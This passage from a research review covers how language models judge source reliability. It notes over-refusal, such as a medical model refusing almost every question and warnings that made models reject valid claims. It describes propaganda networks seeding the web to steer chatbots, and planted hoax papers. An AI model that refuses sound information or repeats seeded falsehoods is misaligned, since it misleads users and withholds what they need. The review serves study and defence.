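All the models except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that such models did much better on all three tasks. The advantage is clear for contradictions, but on the other two tasks it comes mostly from Gemini's results, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o at filtering. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family.

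The low error rates on contradictions show that the models could distinguish good sources from bad, and all of them could identify the better sources when asked. But they often failed to apply this distinction. While planning one summary, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story only if another source corroborated it. No other source did, but the finished summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

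To check that the results didn't depend on synthetic text, the researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one on the same subject from a site that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had marked unreliable. A language model added conflicting versions of a trivial invented detail, such as the color of someone's shirt, to the two articles. GPT-4o's error rate rose to 28.8% and Gemini's to 24.0%, perhaps because two news articles are harder to tell apart than an encyclopedia entry and a 4chan post.

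Most of Gemini's errors on the real pairs were abstentions. It answered that it didn't know in 22% of cases and gave the wrong detail in only about 2%. In one reply it described the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still didn't give the color of Colin Powell's shirt. That was too cautious, because with two equally likely colors and the values used earlier for a good and a poor source (r = 0.9 and r = 0.2), the color in the Reuters article would have a probability of 0.93.

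Abstaining is less obviously the best response to the first task. If an agency could have any of very many budgets, and an unreliable source picks one at random, the reliability formula gives a figure from a source with r = 0.2 a probability of about 0.20. Stating that figure as fact is a credulity error. But the figure is still far more probable than any other, so a user might be best served by hearing it with a warning that it comes from fan fiction. The test would count that answer as an error, because it accepts only abstention.

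The test can't detect whether a model discounts doubtful sources too much. In the second task, the correct answer is by definition the one in the good source. In the third, a model that never used anything from Reddit would lose no points, although Reddit posts are often accurate. The models had been told to ignore doubtful documents, so those that used the posts failed to follow instructions, but the scores don't measure whether the instructions were wise.

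### Real news sites and numerical questions

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, which is newer than any model in the SMeL results but has since been superseded. They first asked each model a numerical question, such as how many pupils per teacher Angola had in 1984. They then told the model that a particular news site had given a different answer, and asked for an updated answer. The answer attributed to the site was the true one multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites were real, and their reliability scores came from Lin and colleagues' combined ratings.

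A model that used those reputations would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was only 0.02 to 0.06. The questions had answers on very different scales, which could hide an effect, so the researchers also compared trials with the same question and the same multiplier. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Neither popularity nor reliability mattered much, though popularity mattered slightly more (0.07 against 0.03).

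These results may differ from the strong preferences that Schuster and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found because those experiments made the model choose between two sources, while Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one source at a time to a model that already had its own answer. Results for two of the models were similar when the prompt presented the claim as a web search result.

Asking the models to rate each site before answering helped a little. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so they were partly accurate. The size of their changes then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the expert scores. Inaccurate ratings and a failure to apply the ratings therefore both contributed to the problem.

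Newer and larger models were better at keeping a correct answer when given a false claim. GPT-5 did so 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones, which suggests that they kept their answers because they had more knowledge of the subject.

In 20% of all trials, a model started with a wrong answer and kept it. This figure doesn't measure over-discounting, because about four-fifths of the sites' claims were false and rejecting them was often sensible. The experiment does include trials in which a poorly rated site gave the true answer to a model that had started with a wrong one. Comparing these with trials in which well-rated sites made the same claims would measure over-discounting directly. The difference would probably be small, since the models hardly responded to reliability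 and seem to have ignored bad reputations as well as good ones on these questions.

### False advice in hospital notes

In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and co-authors tested the opposite case, false claims in text that looks authoritative. The cold milk line in the discharge note at the start of this report comes from their data. They tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to the journal's commentary, which is reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. The figures in Mount Sinai's press release are nine models and more than a million prompts.

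*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, describes three sets of material. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each real discharge note in the first set. For the second, physicians picked 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third contained invented clinical cases that two physicians had checked. There were 300 of these cases, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

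For each item, the models received a neutral question asking whether the text contained anything medically incorrect, then the same item in ten rhetorical wrappers, each based on a common fallacy. The figures below combine those reported in Science-Based Medicine, a blog that examines medical claims, and in Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*.

| Material and wording | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
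| All material, neutral question | 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral question | 46% |
| Reddit myths, neutral question | 9% |
| All material, endorsed by a senior clinician | 35% |
| All material, with a warning that ignoring the advice could be dangerous | 34% |
| All material, described as having many supporters | About 12% |

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46% and 9% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. The Reddit posts repeated common myths, such as the supposed benefits of rectal garlic, and the models may well have been trained on articles debunking them. Physicians invented the false recommendations in the notes, and some of these are more plausible, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test.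 A reader who ignored format might still accept more of the claims in the notes.

The invented cases also count against the explanation that clinical language alone makes models credulous. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that physicians wrote these cases, yet the models accepted few of the false claims in them. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to put the same false advice into a discharge note and a Reddit post, much as the prompt experiments held a claim fixed and changed its source.

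The wrappers come closer to such a test because they leave the medical claim unchanged. The senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only three percentage points overall, and some of that increase may come from the prompts' wording rather than the clinician's authority. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asks the model to look for incorrect information, while the clinician version asks whether the statement is correct. A model that tends to say yes would flag an error in the first case and accept the claim in the second. The endorsement raised acceptance for the notes and the invented cases but barely changed it for the Reddit myths.

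The drop was much larger, from 32% to 12%, when a claim supposedly had many supporters. The models may have learned that people often appeal to popularity when they have no better argument. But every item in the study contained misinformation, as HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* notes, so any increase in suspicion improved the score. If models also rejected sound advice, such as washing hands before meals, when told that many people support it, the apparent improvement would partly be over-discounting.

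The acceptance rate can be misleading on its own. MediPhi, one of the medical models, accepted 0% of the false claims, but Dennstädt explains that this was because it refused to answer almost everything. Among the models that did answer, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false claims and the small model Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. Models trained further on medical text generally did worse than general-purpose ones.

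The models also showed some sign of excessive suspicion. When asked whether a text contained a logical fallacy, they wrongly reported one in up to 62% of the neutral prompts. That question concerns the argument and not the medical facts, so the result doesn't show how often the models would reject good advice. Adding unaltered discharge notes to the test would show that.

### An example with three documents

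Since models often fail to apply what they know about sources, some researchers have supplied credibility scores from outside and changed the system so that it has to use them. One example helps compare the methods. A user asks how many reports of death after COVID-19 vaccination VAERS had received by 29 December 2021, and the search returns three documents with invented credibility scores out of 10:

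- a hospital's web page, with a score of 9;
- a newspaper article, with a score of 7;
- an article on a fringe health site, with a score of 2.

In the first version of the example, the hospital and the newspaper give the correct figure of 10,483, and the fringe site gives 100,000. In the second, the fringe site gives the correct figure, while the hospital page only explains how VAERS works and the newspaper only reports the number of vaccine doses. A good system would answer 10,483 both times, but in the second version it would also name the source and, if possible, check the figure in VAERS.

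### Training on credibility grades

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models to take account of credibility grades in the prompt. They graded documents and individual sentences as high, medium or low, then gave GPT-3.5 a question, the graded text and the correct answer. GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation that reached the answer by referring to both the content and the grades. They fine-tuned the models on about 15,000 such examples.

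The grades in training reflected how well the text matched the question, and had nothing to do with who wrote it. In the tests, the researchers added the document's age and source. If R is the relevance level from 1 to 3, T is the document's age and S is the source's reliability from 1 to 3, then

credibility = min(max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1), S)

The floor function rounds down, so a document loses one level each time its age passes another multiple of the threshold. Taking the minimum means that nothing can make up for a poor source. The fringe article in the example may be new and match the question perfectly (R = 3), but its grade is low in both versions because S = 1.

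One test has 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, each with one genuine article and one or more fake articles written by language models. Each question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | No grades | Grades in the prompt | After training on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| ChatGPT | 23.1% | 40.8% | Not trained |
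| Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% | Not trained |

Without training, grades helped some of these older models a lot and others hardly at all, and they made Llama 2 70B worse. After training, the two smaller models did much better. However, every genuine article in this test had high source reliability and every fake one had low reliability, so the best strategy was to disbelieve anything with a low grade. A model that had learned this strategy would leave out the correct figure in the second version of the VAERS example, and Pan and colleagues' test would not reveal the problem.

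### Lowering attention to doubtful documents

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes how a model processes the documents without training it. Language models contain many components called attention heads. As the model produces each token, each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. A token with more weight can have more influence on the head's output.

CrAM works in four steps:

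1. It rescales the credibility scores so that the best document gets 1 and the worst gets 0: new score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score). The question and instructions also get 1.
2. It multiplies each attention weight by the score of the document that the token came from.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It does this only in the heads that matter most. To find them, the researchers changed one head at a time on 100 examples and measured how far the probability of a known wrong answer fell.

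In the VAERS example, the rescaled scores are 1 for the hospital page, (7 − 2) / (9 − 2) = 0.71 for the newspaper and 0 for the fringe site. Suppose an attention head originally gave 40% of its attention to the fringe article and 20% each to the question, the hospital page and the newspaper. After the change, it gives 37% to the question, 37% to the hospital page, 26% to the newspaper and none to the fringe article.

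That works well in the first version. In the second, the weights are the same because they don't depend on what the documents contain. The selected heads then can't attend to the only document with the answer, though the unchanged heads still can. The weights also depend on relative scores, so if the three documents had scores of 10, 10 and 9, the one with 9 would lose all its attention in the selected heads.

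Deng and colleagues tested the method on two sets of general knowledge questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, using Wikipedia documents and false articles written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Documents and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four accurate documents | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Four accurate and one false, no scores | 16.0 | 36.8 |
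| The same, with GPT-3.5's scores in the prompt | 24.2 | 49.5 |
| The same, removing documents with low GPT-3.5 scores | 26.6 | 57.7 |
| The same, lowering attention according to GPT-3.5's scores | 30.7 | 62.2 |
| The same, lowering attention according to perfect scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |

One false document among five roughly halved the model's accuracy. Lowering attention to documents worked better than removing them, which fits the concern that removal discards useful information when the scores are wrong. This result is indirect evidence that over-discounting does harm, but all the accurate documents came from Wikipedia, so none was a true account from a poor source.

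With perfect scores, the model did better on Natural Questions than it had with no false document. The researchers think this happened because some false articles named the correct answer in order to deny it. One stated that Einstein, not Roentgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model that distrusted the article could still have picked up Roentgen's name. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a system can discount a document and still use something accurate in it, but few real sites would supply the right answer this way.

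### Estimating reliability from agreement

Both methods need someone to provide the scores. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them from how often sources agree. Their system, RA-RAG, starts with a set of test questions drawn from the sources' own documents:

1. For each question, the model writes a separate answer from each source's documents. If a source has nothing relevant, its answer is "I don't know".
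2. The system groups answers with the same meaning, and each source votes for its own. At first all votes count equally.
3. Each source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that matched the winning ones. Questions it couldn't answer don't count.
4. With N sources, the weight of a source's vote becomes Nw − 1. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it has found a set number with relevant content, then takes a weighted vote among them.

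In the VAERS example, suppose the hospital matched the winning answers 90% of the time, the newspaper 80% and the fringe site 40%. With three sources, their votes get weights of 1.7, 1.4 and 0.2. In the first version, 10,483 beats 100,000 by 3.1 to 0.2. In the second, the hospital and the newspaper have no answer, so the system skips them and returns the fringe site's figure.

RA-RAG therefore doesn't over-discount in the second version. But it would also have given the same site's figure of 100,000 if no other source had supplied a total. This is the situation in the SMeL Test's first task, where the correct response was to abstain. A system with only the three documents can't tell the two cases apart. To do well in both, it would have to look for further evidence, or report the figure and say where it came from.

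Agreement is also a poor guide to reliability when sources copy each other. Suppose three of five sites republish the same false articles and the other two are accurate. The false answers win the first vote by three to two. The method then gives the copying sites a perfect reliability score and a weight of 4, and the accurate ones a score of zero and a weight of −1. Further rounds change nothing. *CrEst* (2025) measures agreement between documents instead of sources, and could make the same mistake. Hwang and colleagues report that their method consistently beat the alternatives when sources differed in reliability, but they constructed the sources for those experiments themselves.

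Another approach is to leave the source labels visible and let the model resolve disagreements. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes Astute RAG, a system that does this. Keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA. Labels alone seem to have little effect, which is consistent with the SMeL results.

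### Reporting disagreement

A system can also tell the user that its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how well an answer does this. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with every document, labeling the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The first of two scores is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The second is the average, over all claims, of

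contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both scores. In the first version of the VAERS example, two documents support the plain answer "10,483" and one contradicts it, which gives scores of 1 and 1/3. If the answer instead reports that two documents give 10,483 and a third gives 100,000, both scores fall to zero, because each document supports part of the answer and partial support counts.

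With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labeling method correctly identified whether the documents conflicted in 93% of 2,293 test cases, and more than half of a sample of its errors were mistakes in the test's own labels. Liu and colleagues then scored newer models on 100 controversial questions. About 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's answers left out a conflict in the documents, and instructions to be balanced only reduced this to 50%. For Qwen3 32B, the strongest such instruction made the score slightly worse.

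Liu and colleagues also report that telling a model about the conflicts in its sources made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

ConflictScore ignores source reliability, so a contradiction from the fringe site counts as much as one from the hospital. This partly protects against over-discounting, because an answer that ignores a poor source's objection scores worse whether or not the objection is true. It could also encourage false balance, with every fringe claim mentioned beside the evidence against it. ConflictScore also doesn't penalize a system for leaving out a true claim that no other document disputes, so in the second version of the example, an answer that described how VAERS works but omitted the total would get a perfect score.

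### True claims in poor sources

The SMeL Test, Omar's medical material and Pan and colleagues' news questions all reward a system for rejecting whatever a poor source contributes. Hwang and colleagues' simulations include poor sources that are sometimes right. In one setup, each source is correct either 90% or 10% of the time and covers 60% of the questions. With four sources, each would be the only one with a document on about 6% of the questions it covers, and some of those documents would be accurate despite coming from bad sources. But a single accuracy figure for the whole test can't show how the system handled them.

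*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a benchmark, MIST, that presents each question with no added text, with text pointing to a wrong answer, with text pointing to the correct answer, and with irrelevant text. A model that ignores all added text will resist the misleading text but gain nothing from the correct text. Researchers could adapt this design to test for over-discounting by giving both the misleading and the correct text a good source label in some trials and a poor one in others. If the model also had independent evidence that the correct text was right, a smaller benefit from that text under the poor label would indicate over-discounting.

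There is some evidence that telling models to be careful can make them reject good information. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave six models sources with statistically impossible figures and tested three warnings. The mildest asked only for critical thinking, another asked the model to check that the numbers were consistent, and the strongest listed the exact checks that would expose the error. The two more specific warnings made some models trust the impossible figures less, but they also reduced trust in valid ones. Under one prompt used elsewhere in the study, every model criticized all of the valid claims, yet would have scored perfectly on a test containing only false ones.

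## Audits of deployed chatbots: propaganda sites and an invented disease

In the retrieval experiments, researchers chose the documents the model read. A commercial chatbot searches the live web, where anyone can publish, including people who want to change the chatbot's answers. Auditors test these chatbots by asking about claims they know to be false and grading the replies.

Much of this work concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network*, a statement from a Finnish research company, links the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The sites mostly copy Russian state media, Telegram channels and pro-Kremlin influencers, often using machine translation. In March 2025, NewsGuard described a network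 of 150 sites that had spread at least 207 provably false claims, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. The article also cites the American Sunlight Project's estimate that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The share of articles containing false claims can't be calculated from these figures, because one claim can appear in thousands of articles.

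### Links from Wikipedia

In March 2025, CheckFirst and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Wikipedia for links to the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580, together 79% of the total. English Wikipedia had 133, French 28 and German 19.

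DFRLab describes this as laundering because a Wikipedia article can pass on material from sanctioned outlets such as RT under an unfamiliar address. The most frequently linked site was crimea-news.com, which few readers would recognize as part of a propaganda network. The researchers counted links and sorted the articles by subject, but they didn't report how many of the cited claims were false. Many of the links were in biographies or accounts of regional politics.

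The Ukrainian Wikipedia articles with these links often covered Russian military losses. An unreliable pro-Kremlin site would seldom invent a Russian loss, so *a* is low in the reliability formula and such a report deserves more weight than the site's usual claims. A model that rejected every statement with a Pravda link would probably give some of these reports too little weight.

People may also link to a site to refute a claim. DFRLab examined 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts on X) that referred to the network's sites, and most cited the sites to debunk something.

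DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's content. None of them warned users about the network, even when the sources they listed included reports exposing it. The test was small and had no published error rates. It can't show that Wikipedia influenced the answers, because a chatbot with web search can find the sites directly.

### One claim from a fake video to an answer

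A claim that a chatbot repeated in 2026 is easier to trace. It appears in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an audit that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. The claim took three steps:

1. Someone made a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point*. It said that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally.
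2. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video.
3. Asked about the claim in July 2026, Meta AI replied that it came "from a report by French magazine Le Point in 2025".

*Le Point* had published no such report. Meta AI's answer included a caveat that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

A domain rating would have made this error worse, because *Le Point*'s good reputation would have counted in favor of a claim the magazine never made. Looking for the report on the magazine's own site could have exposed the error. Wikipedia had no role in this trace, and DFRLab did not follow any claim from a Wikipedia link into a chatbot's answer.

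### Why one audit reports 33% and another 5%

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. They did the audit for NewsGuard, which sells reliability data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that only 5% of answers supported such claims.

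| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | On 15 false narratives | 13 prompts, each used 32 times |
| Answers | Apparently 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Citations of the network | By seven chatbots | In 8% of answers (34) |

The total of 450 answers is an inference from percentages reported by Gizmodo. The chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% and gave no real answer 18.22%. These figures fit 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, which would mean each chatbot was asked three questions about each narrative.

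NewsGuard's wording was one reason for the high rate. *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) gives the example of a question asking why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned it, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. The question presupposes the ban, so a chatbot that tends to accept its user's assumptions could fail here without any exposure to Pravda pages.

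Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard. Those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 supporting answers were among them, the rate would be 13%, far below 33%. To account for the difference, NewsGuard's other questions would have to have been much harder.

The choice of chatbots could also matter. Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, all among NewsGuard's ten. If those four had supported false claims only 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit too, the other six would have had to support them 53% of the time to bring the average to 33.55%. That is possible, but it would be a very large difference between products.

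Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard also mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had not published its full prompts or its coding rules, which define what counts as a failure, so outsiders can't tell how many answers this affected.

In Alyukov and colleagues' data, only four of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network used it to support a false claim. A rule that treats every citation of the network as a failure would also count the other 30, raising the failure rate from 5% to about 12%. Some of those 30 deserve criticism, since about a third presented Pravda's version among "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

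*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, uses an even broader measure and gives a much higher figure. It counts citations of propaganda that suits US adversaries, and reports that major AI platforms cited such material most of the time when answering questions about international conflicts. This count would include an answer that cites a state outlet to report what a government said, or to contradict it.

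The chatbots in the second audit may have had an advantage because it came later. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report attracted wide attention. By then, search engines could return new articles debunking some of the same claims, and developers had had time to respond.

The 5% figure is also less precise than a sample of 416 suggests. ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok gave inconsistent verdicts on a repeated prompt only 3–4% of the time, so most repeats added little new information. The 5% is an average across chatbots with very different rates. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers in both test locations, accounting for 14 of the 21 cases, while the combined rate for the other three was about 2%.

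Neither audit estimates how often ordinary users see Russian disinformation, because neither used a representative sample of the questions people ask. NewsGuard's audit is closer to a stress test. The lower figure comes from testing four popular products on a mixture of broad and obscure claims.

### Deliberate seeding and data voids

Sadeghi and Blachez attribute the failures to the practice, often called "LLM grooming", of publishing large amounts of material so that language models will train on it or retrieve it. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence that he hoped to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that the network succeeded.

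Alyukov and colleagues prefer another explanation, data voids, which are subjects on which a search finds little or nothing from reliable sources. A chatbot that has to answer then uses whatever it can find. They reasoned that successful seeding would lead chatbots to cite the network on many kinds of question, while data voids would lead to citations only on narrow ones.

The citations followed the second pattern. Fourteen came from the five NewsGuard prompts and 20 from five prompts written to match very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Lawfare describes a similar contrast. News outlets had covered the massacre of civilians in Bucha heavily in many languages, and when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about it, all but the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly called it a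 Russian atrocity.

This is reasonable evidence that voids matter, though it comes from only 13 questions, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. It is weaker evidence against seeding, because both explanations could be true. A network that publishes millions of pages will fill many voids even without looking for them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them, which suggests that it isn't targeting particular voids, though it could still be seeding the web in bulk. In *Talking points*, an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) treats voids as a possible target of hostile states.

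NewsGuard has also moved closer to this explanation. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, blames missing coverage.

A void can be evidence against a claim. In the earlier example, a poor source raised the probability of a claim from 0.30 to 0.39. Suppose reliable outlets would have reported the story 90% of the time if it were true, and never if it were false. Finding no such report lowers the probability from 0.39 to 0.06. If the story were about a village council, and reliable outlets would report it only 10% of the time if it were true, finding no report would lower the probability only to 0.37.

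The claim that a president banned Donald Trump's social network belongs in the first group. A chatbot that found this claim only on Pravda sites should therefore have rated it less likely to be true, rather than treating those sites as the best evidence available.

### Later rounds

NewsGuard has repeated a broader audit of false claims in the news from any source. The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) with NPR's result.

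| Test | Chatbots | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | 18% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | More than 28% |
| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | About 25% |

The rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that the models became worse at judging claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and had given them web access. In the March 2025 audit, the chatbots' failure rate would have been 41% instead of 34% if they had answered the questions they declined and failed on those as often as on the rest.

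Each round's result also depends on which claims it tests. The January 2026 round used only ten, so a few unusually obscure ones could change the result noticeably. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

NPR published its coding rules. The researchers took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. An answer counted as a debunk only if it began by challenging the claim, analyzed it or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of this were labeled "muddled" and counted as failures, so the 25% failure rate includes some answers that contained useful warnings.

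The chatbots handled some recent claims well. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise. When asked about the number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. It thus reported the claim and its apparent source without ruling out that the number was correct.

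NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the results themselves, and Microsoft Bing's summaries did worse than Google's. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

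Sources still seemed to matter for at least one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, which cited state-aligned sites more often in failed answers than in successful ones. Those sites may have caused the failures, or the questions may have been hard because few other sites covered them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his own audits he had found more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

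### An invented eye disease

In the Pravda audits, chatbots sometimes repeated claims from sites with poor reputations. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tested chatbots with false claims in a more respectable format. In early 2024, she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, they described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

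The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April. Its abstract says that the disease affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that a program can detect it with 92% accuracy. Readers don't learn that "this entire paper is made up" until the results section. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a randomized trial with statistically significant results. Its description of the methods mentions "fifty made-up individuals", but its abstract simply calls them participants.

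Both papers also contain jokes. The funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the first paper thanks a colleague for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

Chatbots presented the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania and others from questions about discolored eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They mentioned bixonimania after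 she ruled out other causes and said she spent a lot of time at a screen.

These published accounts show that the error happened but not how often. They don't give how many questions were asked or the share of answers that mentioned the disease.

Human researchers made the same mistake. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a peer-reviewed study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, in the journal *Cureus*. They found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time at screens. In discussing this, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint, which gave the claim the support of a peer-reviewed article. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation made language models more likely to treat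 the disease as real, though she didn't describe a comparison that would isolate its effect.

The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (2026) says that the article contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the editors no longer trust the work's accuracy or provenance. The three researchers disagreed with the decision. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, nearly two years after posting it, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". It also took down the first preprint.

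The retraction could lead a model to discount the article too heavily. The sentence about bixonimania is worthless, and the researchers cited a paper whose participants are described in its own text as made up, which is a reason to doubt how carefully they worked. But this doesn't show that their counts of real patients were wrong. A model should stop relying on the article as good evidence, but it has no reason to conclude that the opposite of each finding is true.

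### Which cue failed

The hoax gave readers several warnings, and they needed different kinds of attention to notice them.

The explicit admissions of the hoax were in the body of each paper, and neither abstract contains one. Search systems often give a model only an abstract or a short extract. A chatbot that had only the abstract could not have seen the admission. If it had the full paper, it overlooked a plain statement that the contents were false. The published answers don't show which text each chatbot had, so we can't tell which of these failures occurred.

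A model that learned about the disease in training might have treated it as real even if the training data included the full text. The first paper reveals the hoax in only a few places, such as a remark in its discussion that the condition is "very rare, and made up", while dozens of other sentences present the disease as real. Training rewards a model for predicting all of these sentences. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tag experiments, plain negation did little to limit what a model learned.

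The abstracts contained errors that a model with enough medical and scientific knowledge could have caught. Both define blue light as having wavelengths of 500–700 nanometers, a range that runs from green to red. The second reports a stronger effect in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but the Fitzpatrick scale only has types I to VI. The disease's name also ends in "-mania", a suffix normally used for psychiatric conditions rather than eye conditions.

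The source also contained warning signs, including a label on each preprint marking it as not peer-reviewed and a mention of a university that doesn't exist. A model would need to look up the university to notice that it was invented. No independent medical source described the disease. This was a more suspicious kind of data void, because a condition with a known cause, a diagnostic test and a clinical trial should have left traces in textbooks or patient records.

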